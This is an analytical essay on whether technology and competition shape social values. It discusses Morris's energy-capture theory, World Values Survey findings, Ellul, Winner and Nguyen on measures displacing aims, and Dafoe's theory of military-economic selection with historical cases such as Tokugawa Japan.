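The historian Ian Morris makes a much larger claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), that the way a society captures energy largely decides which values on hierarchy, wealth and violence succeed in it. He counts all the energy people use, including food, fuel, animal power and raw materials. A person needs only about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. The table gives his approximate energy figures and his summary of how each kind of society has judged inequality and violence.

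| Source of energy | Kilocalories per person per day | Political hierarchy | Inequality of wealth | Male dominance | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 5,000 | Bad | Bad | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Farming | About 10,000 to 30,000 | Good | Good | Good | Tolerable in fewer cases |
| Fossil fuels | Up to about 230,000 (United States, 2000) | Bad | Tolerable | Bad | Bad |

Foragers own little and can walk away from a bully, so it is hard for anyone to become a chief or get rich. Farmers depend on land, heirs and much forced or poorly paid labour, and large farming states need people who obey. Machines powered by fossil fuels replace muscle, and industrial economies do best with educated workers who can change jobs and customers who have money to spend. Serfdom and the exclusion of women become expensive there. Morris thinks all people share a few concerns, such as fairness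 and avoiding harm, but that societies which interpret them in ways suited to their energy source tend to outcompete the rest.

Morris's theory explains why farming societies on different continents developed kings, nobles and obedient wives without copying one another. It is harder to test than the claim about the plough, because Morris has only three types of society to compare, and they differ in population, literacy and government as well as in energy. There are also large exceptions. Classical Athens was a farming society whose male citizens treated one another as political equals, and the Soviet Union ran on fossil fuels with a steep political hierarchy. Morris can answer that competition eventually removes such exceptions, but if they can last for generations, it's hard to say what evidence would count against his theory.

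The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, one of four critics who reply to Morris in the same book, distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold, and argues that a theory of the first can't replace an account of the second. People who value equality believe that it is right. If they became convinced that they believe this only because it suits an economy that burns coal and oil, they would have a reason to doubt it and might stop acting on it. Korsgaard also offers a different explanation of the history. Perhaps human beings have some ability to recognise what is really valuable, and the power of kings and landlords distorted it for several thousand years. Foragers and modern democrats would then both value equality because they are freer of that distortion, not because equality is useful in both kinds of society.

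Morris replies that he sees no sign of real values separate from the ones people hold. The historical record does not settle the disagreement, because both accounts predict more equality after the farming era. They differ about what would happen if a new technology made equality unprofitable. Morris's theory predicts that people would gradually stop valuing equality, whereas on Korsgaard's account they would no longer recognise something true, though some of them might realise this.

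The classicist Richard Seaford applies Morris's argument to Morris himself. He notes that Morris explains all of history in terms of quantity, efficiency and competition, which are favourite ideas of modern capitalism, and suspects him of reading the values of his own age into every other. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, doubts that such broad measures can capture what life in past societies was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks which values would survive if the energy supply collapsed. If Morris is right, support for equality would probably weaken.

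Morris's theory only partly supports the idea that technology comes to dominate values. People in his fossil-fuel societies sincerely believe in democracy and women's rights rather than in efficiency. But in his account those beliefs spread because they help a society capture energy and compete, so a technical standard determines which beliefs spread even though hardly anyone holds it as a value.

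### What the World Values Survey found

*Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, offers the broadest direct evidence on what people in industrial societies value. It places countries on two scales using the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to people in a growing number of countries since 1981. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, trust in other people and a wish to take part in decisions.

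In their account, the two movements happened at different stages of economic development. Industrialisation brought secular-rational values, as factories and bureaucracies replaced religious authority with rules and expertise. This is fairly close to what critics of technology fear. But as countries grew richer and more people worked in services, values moved mainly towards self-expression, and people became less willing to defer to bosses and experts as well as to priests.

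Earlier surveys in Western Europe found a similar pattern. From 1970 researchers asked people which of four national goals were most important: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. In the early 1970s people who chose order and prices heavily outnumbered those who chose participation and free speech, but by 2006 the two groups were about the same size. Each generation mostly kept its outlook as it aged, so much of the change came from younger people replacing older ones. Inglehart attributes the shift to people growing up without fear of hunger or war, who take security for granted and come to care more about other things.

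People in the richest industrial societies have come to put more weight on autonomy and self-expression, which often get in the way of efficiency. This is strong evidence against a general drift towards technical aims in what individuals value, because if industrial technology steadily pushed populations that way, these societies should show it most clearly.

It is weaker evidence about institutions. Respondents don't have to choose between efficiency and, say, privacy or beauty on the self-expression scale. Another survey question comes closer to this, because they choose which national aim should come first: economic growth, strong defence, more say for people at work and in their communities, or more beautiful cities and countryside. In many countries growth is the most common answer. A population can become more tolerant and independent-minded while its ministries and companies still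 put output first, and people may approve of that priority.

Technology is also only a distant cause in this explanation, which attributes changes in values mainly to wealth and security. But countries that grew rich from oil have often kept traditional values. Values also still vary with religious and imperial history. Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian countries form recognisable groups even at similar levels of income.

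Alemán and Woods (2016) found that the answers behind these scales correlate differently across countries, so a Swedish score and a Nigerian one may not measure the same attitude. Welzel and Inglehart replied that the national averages still predict what they should, such as how democratic a country is. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that their values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving furthest from the rest. The turn to self-expression may therefore be partly a Western development and not a universal effect of industry.

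### How large and how lasting

Plough ancestry accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between countries in women's employment, and 11 per cent of the variation in women's ownership of firms. Those are sizeable shares for something that happened so long ago, but most of the variation has other causes. More recent changes can outweigh plough ancestry. Alesina and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970, which is more than the 12-point gap associated with the plough.

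Soap operas had a modest effect by the same standard. Brazilian fertility fell from 5.8 to 2.9 children per woman between 1970 and 1991. If a 6 per cent fall in yearly births carried over to whole lifetimes, Globo would account for roughly a tenth of the decline.

How long such effects last is less certain. *Persistence* (2023), which re-examines seven studies of how ancestors' experiences and values affect their descendants, finds moderate evidence that some effects last for generations. Evidence from the children of immigrants suggests that the plough's influence is one of these, though half or more of it may disappear once a family lives under different laws and employers. La Ferrara and colleagues followed births for up to ten years after Globo arrived, but the survey in India ended after three years, so nobody knows whether the women whose villages got cable still thought differently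 a decade later.

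## How efficiency can displace the aims it was meant to serve

According to the World Values Survey, people in rich industrial countries have come to value self-expression more, but their schools, ministries and companies may still put output first. Several philosophers think nobody chose this priority. They think people build a system to serve an aim and then gradually adjust the aim to what the system can deliver.

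Jacques Ellul, Langdon Winner and Neil Postman each supply parts of this account. Put together, their claims make an argument with six premises:

1. People adopt an efficient method because it serves an aim they already have.
2. Large systems built on such methods work well only if the people who run them can plan, measure and control what the systems depend on.
3. A measure of success captures only part of the original aim.
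4. People who are judged by the measure put their effort into that part.
5. In time they mistake the measured part for the whole aim and no longer notice what they have given up.
6. This happens in most fields of life, and changes in one field encourage the same change in others.

The conclusion is that efficiency determines what the society pursues, even if few of its members would have chosen this. The first four premises are fairly ordinary. The argument mostly depends on the fifth, in which a means becomes an end, and the sixth, which extends the problem beyond particular institutions.

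### Ellul on technique

Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French in 1954, gives the most sweeping version of this argument. By "technique" he means any method or tool that people choose for its efficiency, including filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as lathes. He thinks technique grows by "self-augmentation", in which each advance makes others possible and the problems caused by one technique create demand for another. Thousands of people contribute small improvements, but none of them directs the whole. He concludes that technical progress is irreversible within a civilisation and tends to accelerate.

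He argues that as technical means multiply, people lose sight of the ends. A century and a half earlier, people could say what technology was for. By his time, its purposes had become abstractions, unstated assumptions, or promises about a distant future such as communist society. He thinks that even comfort and hygiene no longer seem to be goals, since technical work often requires people to give them up. His examples are the scientists living in the desert at Los Alamos and would-be astronauts in uncomfortable training camps. These are weak examples, because soldiers and monks have long put up with discomfort for an aim they could state.

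Ellul is more persuasive about what happens when people notice they have lost their purpose. He says technicians will look for a new one by technical methods. They will classify human needs using biology, psychology and sociology, consider only what they can treat mathematically, and leave everything else to "the sphere of dreams". People who search this way can find only purposes that suit their methods.

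### Reverse adaptation

*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) begins with the ordinary picture of tool use, in which someone wants a result, picks a tool, uses it and judges the outcome by what they originally wanted. In a large technical system, hardly anyone goes through that whole sequence. Consumers encounter the system only at the end, and workers run one part of it. Under these conditions, people may start to apply the system's standards to the rest of their lives. Winner's example is the speed-reading course, which treats reading as a way to take in the most information per minute and makes no allowance for stopping to think.

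People's aims also become tied to particular equipment. The wish to travel becomes a wish for a car, and the wish to talk to distant people becomes a need for telephone service. Anyone who depends on the equipment then has a reason to support the whole system that keeps it running. Winner remarks that he votes for his electricity company's entire network whenever he switches on his typewriter.

Measurement can change an aim even further. American high-school seniors in the 1970s often spent much of their time preparing for college entrance tests marked by computer. The multiple-choice questions could not assess how well a student wrote. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the College Board did not test it. This is good evidence that people direct their effort towards what others measure, but weaker evidence that they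 forget the rest, since the teachers who gave the warning still cared about writing.

Winner then describes five ways in which the organisations behind large systems adjust society's aims to suit themselves:

- They control their markets, for example by buying up suppliers or signing long contracts with the state.
- They influence the politicians and regulators who are supposed to control them, as American railways and oil companies did.
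- They look for a new mission when the old one is finished. After the moon landings NASA proposed a space shuttle, a new kind of aircraft and colonies on asteroids, and Winner thinks the underlying argument was always that the organisation must not be broken up.
- They use advertising to create the needs that they then meet.
- They announce a threat or a shortage that justifies their growth. Power companies in the 1970s spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

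Winner often writes as though "the system" wanted these things, although he says he means organisations full of people who think and act. The patterns are easier to believe as claims about managers and engineers whose jobs depend on the organisation. He does not call the resulting needs false. A person can really want an automatic garage door even though the firms that supply it helped create that want. He accepts that people's wants have always depended on what their society could offer, but argues that companies now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did in the past. This is plausible, but he offers no measurement of it.

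He is also more careful than Ellul. He does not think the five patterns are universal, and he accepts that markets influence which inventions people make. His boldest claim, which he offers as a hypothesis, is that beyond a certain level of technical development, a society can no longer risk letting people set purposes freely, because too much depends on keeping its systems running.

### Value capture

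In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) illustrates how a measure can replace an aim. He describes two friends of a relative who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. On a long European holiday, they refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. He doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer to them than the reasons for going to the opera or to dinner.

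Value capture, as he defines it, has three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. They encounter a simpler version of those values in their surroundings, usually a number. That version comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant area of life, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances. Someone who counts steps for a few months and drops the target if she feels no better has not been captured, because she treats the number as a proxy and decides whether to keep using it.

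Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to find out what each was like and think about what they wanted from a legal career. Some schools trained corporate lawyers, and others served poor communities nearby. The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their missions.

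Nguyen separates law school administrators from students. An administrator could dislike the ranking and still have to chase it, which is an ordinary case of bad incentives. Most students, however, seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake and to assume that the aim was to get into the "best" school. This evidence comes from applicants' online discussions, and those who join them may well care more about rank than other applicants do, so the share of students who think this way could be smaller than it looks.

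Groups can also start to pursue a measure in place of the aim it was meant to serve. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned in a long accompanying report that a single ranking was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very eager to climb the ranking, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

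People sometimes describe their values as they did before, but start basing their decisions on a metric. Nguyen calls this application capture. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count and write more like the most cited ones. A survey of her values would find no change. This could explain the gap between what people tell surveys and how their institutions behave. But the explanation is convenient for critics of technology, and they would need to support it with evidence from actual decisions.

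Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. People often buy a Fitbit because they want the motivation, and a shared number makes it easy to explain oneself to strangers. He objects that people learn what suits them from experience, and a value taken unchanged from an institution does not change with that experience. He tried to climb harder and harder rocks, as the sport's difficulty scale encourages, and was miserable until he started looking for elegant climbs instead.

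### A teacher with forty hours

A simple calculation shows how a measure can improve while the aim behind it suffers. Suppose a teacher divides 40 hours between skills that are on the test and skills that are not. Learning in each set of skills grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours help most. Total learning is the sum of the learning in both sets.

| Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Test score | Untested learning | Total learning |
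|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 32 | 8 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 8.49 |
| 40 | 0 | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 |

Moving from 20 hours each of tested and untested skills to 40 hours of tested skills raises the test score by 41 per cent and cuts total learning by 29 per cent. If the teacher gave untested skills half the weight of tested ones, she would choose the middle row, where the score rises by 26 per cent and total learning falls by only 5 per cent. Most of the damage in this example comes from giving untested skills little or no weight, which is why it matters so much whether people use a proxy as a guide or let it replace their aim.

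Suppose the school defines learning as the test score. Its records then show a 41 per cent gain and no loss. A new teacher who wants to go back to 20 hours of each will seem to propose a 29 per cent cut in learning, because the score would fall from 6.32 to 4.47. To win the argument, she needs evidence of learning other than the score, which the school no longer has a reason to collect.

The size of the loss depends on the example's assumptions. If every hour were equally productive, moving hours from one set of skills to the other would leave the total unchanged. If untested skills such as reading for pleasure also raised test scores, a teacher who cared only about scores would still teach some of them. The example also assumes that the teacher already uses her time perfectly. In a school that taught neither set of skills well, introducing a test might do more good than harm.

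### From institutions to whole societies

A captured law school harms one sector. To show that a whole society can be captured in the same way, the argument needs a reason why the change would spread.

Neil Postman described three kinds of culture in his 1992 book *Technopoly*. In a tool-using culture, people use tools to solve physical problems or to serve religion, art and politics, and their shared beliefs limit how they use them. In a technocracy, tools compete with those beliefs. The telescope, for example, helped destroy the belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. But older traditions survive alongside the new outlook, as they did in the early United States. In a technopoly, people look to technology for authority and purpose, and other ways of thinking lose their standing. Postman thought the United States had reached this stage, and pointed to doctors who relied on tests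 instead of their own judgement and to the habit of describing people by their IQ scores.

These mostly describe stages and do not explain why a society would move from one to the next. The critic Alexander Star objected that new tools do not necessarily eliminate older beliefs. Postman's main example, the United States, supports Star's objection because it has remained unusually religious for such a rich country.

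In a 1968 essay, "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished technical questions, about how to reach a given goal, from practical ones, about which goals to live by. Experts can answer technical questions, but people can settle practical ones only by arguing with one another as equals. He argued that after the Second World War, Western governments justified themselves largely by delivering growth and stability, which they treated as technical tasks. This left citizens with little to do except choose between rival teams of managers, and arguments about how to live dropped out of politics.

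Habermas accepts technical reasoning about technical questions, but he wants public argument to decide which aims it should serve. He doesn't share Ellul's belief that technique has escaped control. His essay fits some later developments, such as the transfer of interest-rate decisions from ministers to central banks, but it fits poorly with half a century of public conflict over abortion, immigration and the environment, in which people have argued mostly about how to live.

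According to the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw, every society values things in many ways, for instance by their holiness, beauty, usefulness or price. When societies with different values deal with one another, they rely on what they have in common, because comparing everything they care about would take far more information than they can handle. He argues that wealth became the common measure as colonial rule and then world trade brought more peoples together. He borrows an illustration from Magoroh Maruyama, who observed that drivers on a highway compete on speed because they can distinguish themselves in no other way.

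Van der Leeuw's account explains why traders need a common measure, but it explains less well why anyone would live by that measure at home. Two people can agree on the price of a carpet without agreeing on anything else. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values have moved apart, which also counts against a general convergence, at least in what people tell interviewers. The account works better for governments, which compare themselves by gross domestic product and have to borrow from lenders who compare them the same way.

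### The technocratic paradigm

In the encyclical *Laudato Si*, Pope Francis (2015) traces the ecological crisis to what he calls the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating the method and aims of science and technology as the model for understanding everything, including personal and social life. He describes this paradigm as "undifferentiated and one-dimensional", and says that people have gained enormous power without an ethics or culture strong enough to limit it.

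Francis agrees with Winner that technological products are not neutral, because they create a framework that shapes how people live. He adds in his encyclical that this framework follows the interests of certain powerful groups. He also warns against looking for a separate technical remedy for each environmental problem, because this hides the connections between them. Ellul makes nearly the same complaint about technical solutions to technical problems. But Ellul calls it "vanity" to suppose that anyone can check or guide technique, while Francis insists that people are free to limit technology and direct it towards another kind of progress.

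Leo XIV applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. According to InfoVaticana's *Magnificent Humanitas* (2026), a commentary on the encyclical, he recognises what AI can do for medicine, education and research, and sees the main problem as the technocratic paradigm, not the machine. He holds that technology can never become the supreme criterion for organising society. The two popes have an advantage over most secular critics because they can say that efficiency should be subordinate to the dignity of the human person, as the Church understands it. Readers who don't accept that standard can still accept the diagnosis, but they will need another way to say what is being lost.

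### What could count against Ellul

Ellul's thesis is hard to test. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul says that someone who abandons an excellent method has only found it less efficient "from another point of view". If giving up an efficient method always counts as preferring some other kind of efficiency, no decision could prove him wrong.

A testable version would have to specify the measure of efficiency in advance. One such version is that societies adopt whatever method produces the most for its cost, regardless of the other aims it harms. As a universal law, this is false. The European Union banned barren battery cages from 2012 because they harmed the hens, although they produced eggs very cheaply. Ellul himself reports a forecast from 1960 that by the year 2000 governments would forbid natural reproduction and use artificial insemination to breed the highest human types. No country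 did this, although artificial insemination already existed.

The weaker claim that efficiency usually wins could still be true, but showing it would require counting the outcomes of many ordinary conflicts. Ellul relies on examples, which are easy to find on both sides.

### Whether users can redirect technology

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg accepts that technology is not neutral but denies that it has to develop in one direction. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, he classes Ellul's theory as "substantive", meaning it holds that the tools a society uses shape its whole way of life and that means cannot be separated from ends. Feenberg replies, across several books, that a design reflects the values of whoever had a say in it and can change when more people get a say.

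One of his main cases is Minitel, a network of small home terminals that the French telephone authority handed out in the 1980s, mainly to give people access to information such as the telephone directory. Users soon turned it into a way to chat, flirt and argue with strangers. Another is the campaign by AIDS patients in the United States, who won earlier access to experimental drugs and a say in how clinical trials were run. Medical researchers had treated patients largely as sources of data, and the campaign made them consider patients' other needs too.

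These cases show that users can sometimes change a technology's purpose, but they are weaker evidence of how often users succeed when their aims conflict with the system's. The telephone authority charged for time spent chatting, so the change brought it more business. The AIDS patients and the researchers both wanted effective drugs, and disagreed mainly about speed, risk and who should decide. A harder test is whether users can make a system produce less of what it measures.

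The law schools come closer to that test. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop giving data to *US News*, and dozens of others followed. The deans who took part evidently still knew the difference between a good school and a highly ranked one. Their withdrawal led the magazine to change its formula, but it went on ranking the schools from public information, and the deans couldn't make applicants ignore the rankings.

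### Technology, markets or bureaucracy

Technology's role in the law school example is also unclear. The magazine's ranking and the Human Development Index are both technique in Ellul's sense, but neither needed any particular machine. With a definition this broad, it is easy to find technique behind every displaced aim, so it is hard to tell whether machines, markets or bureaucracies caused the displacement.

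Markets explain only some of the cases. Power companies advertised appliances because they profited from selling electricity, and law schools tried to climb the ranking because they needed applicants. But the Army Corps of Engineers, which Winner counts among the best examples of an organisation that writes its own rules, is a public agency. Soviet factories met planners' output targets with goods nobody wanted, so a measure can displace an aim without a market. Winner says only that economic forces may not be decisive.

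Technology's specific role in these cases is to make some things easy to measure. Manufacturers can build a wristband that counts steps, but not one that detects whether a walk has improved someone's mood. Computers in the 1970s could mark millions of pencilled squares, but not essays. The available equipment therefore influences which simplified version of an aim people are offered, while employers, governments and customers usually decide how much depends on that version. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen mentions both technologies and institutions as possible sources of the simplified version.

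The remedy depends on whether the device or the rewards matter more. A better device, such as a test that includes essays, might help if the device is at fault. But if the rewards are at fault, a better test will only move the distortion elsewhere, and the school should stop tying so much to any one score. The rewards seem to be at fault in most of the cases here, although the Human Development Index shows that prestige alone can be enough to cause distortion. A single school often can't change the rewards. A law school that kept its own mission lost applicants and donations to schools that pursued the ranking.

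## Why competition pushes societies to adopt technologies they might refuse

Societies can face the same problem as a law school that ignores its ranking. If a country refuses a powerful technology that its neighbours adopt, it may lose trade, territory or its independence. This could explain how technologies spread to places where few people wanted them.

Farming may be the oldest example. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases, and Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen this outcome if they had been given the choice. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in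 a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He leaves open whether such a future would be bad.

### Dafoe's theory of rivalry

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave this idea a general form in a 2015 article on technological determinism. Dafoe treats determinism as a matter of degree, although most scholars use "determinist" as a criticism. A claim is more determinist the more it emphasises either technology's tendency to develop on its own or its tendency to shape society. A technology can show one tendency without the other. The ventilator helped to change the definition of death, for example, but that doesn't mean somebody was bound to invent it.

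Determinists also disagree about why technology seems to escape control. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, uses Bruce Bimber's names for two of the answers. Nomological determinists think technology drives social change in a predictable, law-like way. Normative determinists, among whom Dotson counts Ellul and Winner, think it escapes control because people now judge it only by efficiency, profit or some equally narrow idea of progress.

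Dafoe's own mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, needs neither laws of progress nor a loss of other standards. It has roughly four steps:

1. Societies adopt different technologies and organise themselves around them in different ways.
2. Some of these arrangements produce more military and economic power than others.
3. Societies that waste power lose wars, land or trade to stronger rivals, or copy the rivals in order not to lose.
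4. In the long run, the societies that remain resemble one another in whatever affects their power.

Every government can choose freely at each step, but the outcome still looks predetermined because governments that chose differently either lost power or changed their minds.

Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Between 1800 and 1900, all the great powers replaced their sailing battle fleets with steamships, but a historian who studies how one navy gave up sail will find quarrelling admirals, shipyards looking for contracts and decisions that could have gone the other way.

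He also treats military-economic adaptationism as a special case of a wider theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which people try out many combinations of technology and social arrangements and only some last. War and trade help determine which ones last, but so do customers, professions, regulators and churches, which use different standards. The wider theory therefore has room for constructivists, who explain a technology by the aims of the groups that make and use it. Their dispute with determinists becomes partly a question of how strongly rivalry affects which combinations last, compared with other influences.

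The effect on values depends on how the technology spreads. If conquerors replace a population, most of that population's values disappear too. A government that copies its rival's weapons in time to avoid conquest may keep its other institutions, unless using the weapons requires different schools, taxes or social ranks.

### How fast selection works

Suppose that two ways of life compete, and that A grows faster than B by a fraction s each year. Growth could mean growth in people, output or land. After t years,

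ratio of A to B = starting ratio × e^(st),

where e is about 2.718. To rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the total, A has to go from a ratio of 1 to 9 to a ratio of 9 to 1, which is an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the rise takes 4.39/s years.

| Yearly advantage (s) | Years to go from 10% to 90% | Share after 50 years, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,394 | 10.5% |
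| 1% | 439 | 15.5% |
| 5% | 88 | 57.5% |

An advantage of a tenth of a per cent is too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime, but over a few thousand years it is enough to replace one way of life with another. Even an advantage of 1 per cent would be hard to see after fifty years. This is one reason why researchers can find free choice everywhere when they study a single decade, but hardly any when they study a millennium.

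The table applies only if the advantage stays constant, which has not been true recently. Assadi argues that technology has changed so quickly in modern times that competition has not had time to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage. If technological change slows, small advantages would have time to matter again.

People can also switch from one way of life to the other. Suppose that s is 1 per cent, and that each year 0.5 per cent of the people who live in way A leave it for way B. A's share then levels off at half of the total, because at that point the people it loses cancel out its faster growth. More generally, if a fraction d leaves each year, A's share levels off at 1 − d/s. A slow-growing way of life can therefore last indefinitely if enough people prefer it.

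B's share can also fall without B shrinking. If B's population stays at ten million while A's grows to a billion, B goes from a majority to 1 per cent. B disappears only if A can take its land, outbid it for what it needs or persuade its children to leave. Conquest does not follow the formula, since it can end a way of life in a year.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the best-known case of a country that supposedly gave up a powerful weapon. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, described it in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Firearms reached Japan from Europe in 1543, and Japanese craftsmen copied and improved them. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews, guns had prevailed over swords by 1575, and Japanese weapons were arguably more advanced than European ones. In Perrin's account, the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years after 1637,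 partly because they felt that guns diminished their users.

Historians of Japan mostly reject this account. Enomoto notes that most English-language work on Japanese gun control draws heavily on Perrin, although Japanese historians have dismissed his argument. Peter Lorge, quoted in the essay *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, says that the Japanese never gave up guns and that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Conrad Totman wrote in a review of Perrin's book that "Guns went out of style because war ended." The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, had defeated their last major domestic rivals by 1615. After they put down a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, but farmers kept using matchlocks to drive wild boar off their fields.

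The historians' version fits Dafoe's theory better than Perrin's, in which Japan gave up an effective weapon for the sake of its other values. The historians argue that rulers and gunsmiths had little reason to improve guns because nobody was about to attack. Both versions depend on Japan having a single government, being surrounded by sea and strictly limiting foreign contact.

Those conditions ended in 1853, when an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Within fifteen years opponents of the shogunate had overthrown it, and the new government began building an army that could resist Western ones. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's role as hereditary warriors, and in 1876 it banned most of them from wearing swords in public. Foreign rivalry had helped to destroy a social hierarchy that had lasted since the early 1600s.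 But it mainly removed institutions that hindered military power. Japan kept its religions and its emperor, whom the new government made more important.

Perrin also thought the case proved that life can be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, could not see how it proved this. The case does suggest that a society can go two centuries without much pressure from rivals.

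### Too much competition or too little

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how competition might eliminate the things people value most. He suggests that music, humour, play and conversation, which take a great deal of effort, may have survived partly because they helped our ancestors, for instance as displays of health or intelligence that were hard to fake. If people could prove their abilities more easily by letting others inspect them directly, such displays would waste effort, and those who gave them up would do better. In his most extreme scenario, minds run as software and replace more and more of their own parts with standard modules bought from others, until the economy is highly productive but nobody in it is conscious.

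Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. They require that joyless competitors are more productive, that their advantage lasts, and that the others can't protect what they own. Assadi adds that competition could change what people value before anyone stops the competition. If a later generation gained control of its future, it would choose according to values that competition had already changed.

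The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry, arguing in *Our Big Oops* that competition between cultures has become too weak. He says cultures stay suited to their circumstances only if there are many different ones and the badly adapted ones fail faster than customs and circumstances change. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly, and war, famine or disease often destroyed the badly adapted ones. Most have since merged into national cultures and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, in which shared values shift away from those that would keep a society going.

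Hanson's best example is low fertility. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink. Small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), have been doubling every twenty years, and he thinks they would come to dominate the world in a few centuries. The arithmetic is correct, since a group of one million growing at that rate reaches eight billion in about 260 years. But the group would have to keep most of its children throughout, while its neighbours offered them an easier life. His other examples, including mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on education, are weaker because he offers no measurements in the essay and each problem could easily have another cause.

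Bostrom and Hanson could both be right, because competition does not affect everything equally. Hanson thinks that technology and business practices are still improving at a record rate because a single firm can change them by itself. Norms that a whole society shares are much harder to vary, so competition has few alternatives to select from. If so, technical methods will keep getting more efficient while values drift in other directions. The World Values Survey found that rich countries moved towards self-expression, which is consistent with this. Hanson suspects that rich societies are returning to the attitudes of foragers, with more leisure and democracy and less religion, whereas Morris thinks modern attitudes spread because they suit economies that run on fossil fuels.

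Even if values are drifting away from efficiency, people may still be unable to refuse the technologies that their rivals use.

### Bicycles, chariots and Cahokia

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker question whether "more efficient" means anything before people have decided what a technology is for. Their 1984 essay helped to found the social construction of technology, and its main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, because riding it was fast and took nerve. Many women and older men considered it unsafe for much the same reasons. So whether the machine was a success depended on which group was judging it, and the low "safety" bicycle took about two decades to become the standard design. When air-filled tyres appeared in the late 1880s, their makers offered them as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists laughed at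 them until bicycles with air tyres began to win races.

This is a good objection to the view that efficiency settles such questions by itself, but the races also show its limits. Cyclists could argue about whether vibration mattered, but not about who had crossed the line first. War is like a race that a country often can't leave. Its citizens can disagree about what makes a good bicycle or a good life, but their opinions don't change whether a foreign army has occupied their capital.

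In *War and Technology*, the historian Roland (2009) calls technological determinism a "red herring", even for weapons. He borrows the medievalist Lynn White's image of technology as an open door that no society is forced to enter. White thought the stirrup helped to bring about feudalism in Europe by letting armoured horsemen put their weight behind a lance. He called it a catalyst, because societies with other institutions would have used it differently. Roland also notes that between the world wars the United States and Britain, separated from continental Europe by water, developed strategic bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters.

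The chariot is Roland's strongest example of a technology that military competition made dominant but not permanent. It reached the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE and dominated warfare there for centuries. At the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and Hittites used an estimated 5,000 chariots. Within about a century chariots had lost their dominance, and historians still disagree about whether the cause was iron weapons, new infantry tactics, bankruptcy or something else.

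These examples are much better evidence that people shape how they use a technology than that they can refuse it. No major power between the wars decided to do without an air force. Roland himself writes that states in the region either adopted chariots or stopped competing in interstate war, as we would expect from Dafoe's mechanism. Roland also accepts that people may end up in a situation that they would not have chosen and that does not serve their interests, but he blames political and economic circumstances, not the technology. Dafoe could agree, since rivalry is one of those circumstances.

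In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who studies the history of technological choices, argues that determinists too easily dismiss premodern societies that took unusual paths. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. Neolithic Britons lived close to subsistence, yet they built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in size to the pyramids of Giza. One archaeologist estimated that it took at least as large a share of their output as the space programme took of America's. Maas adds that arguments from competition suffer from survivorship bias. If we look only at the winners, whatever they had in common will seem necessary for winning. Yet some peoples with fewer technologies defeated or outlasted the states around them.

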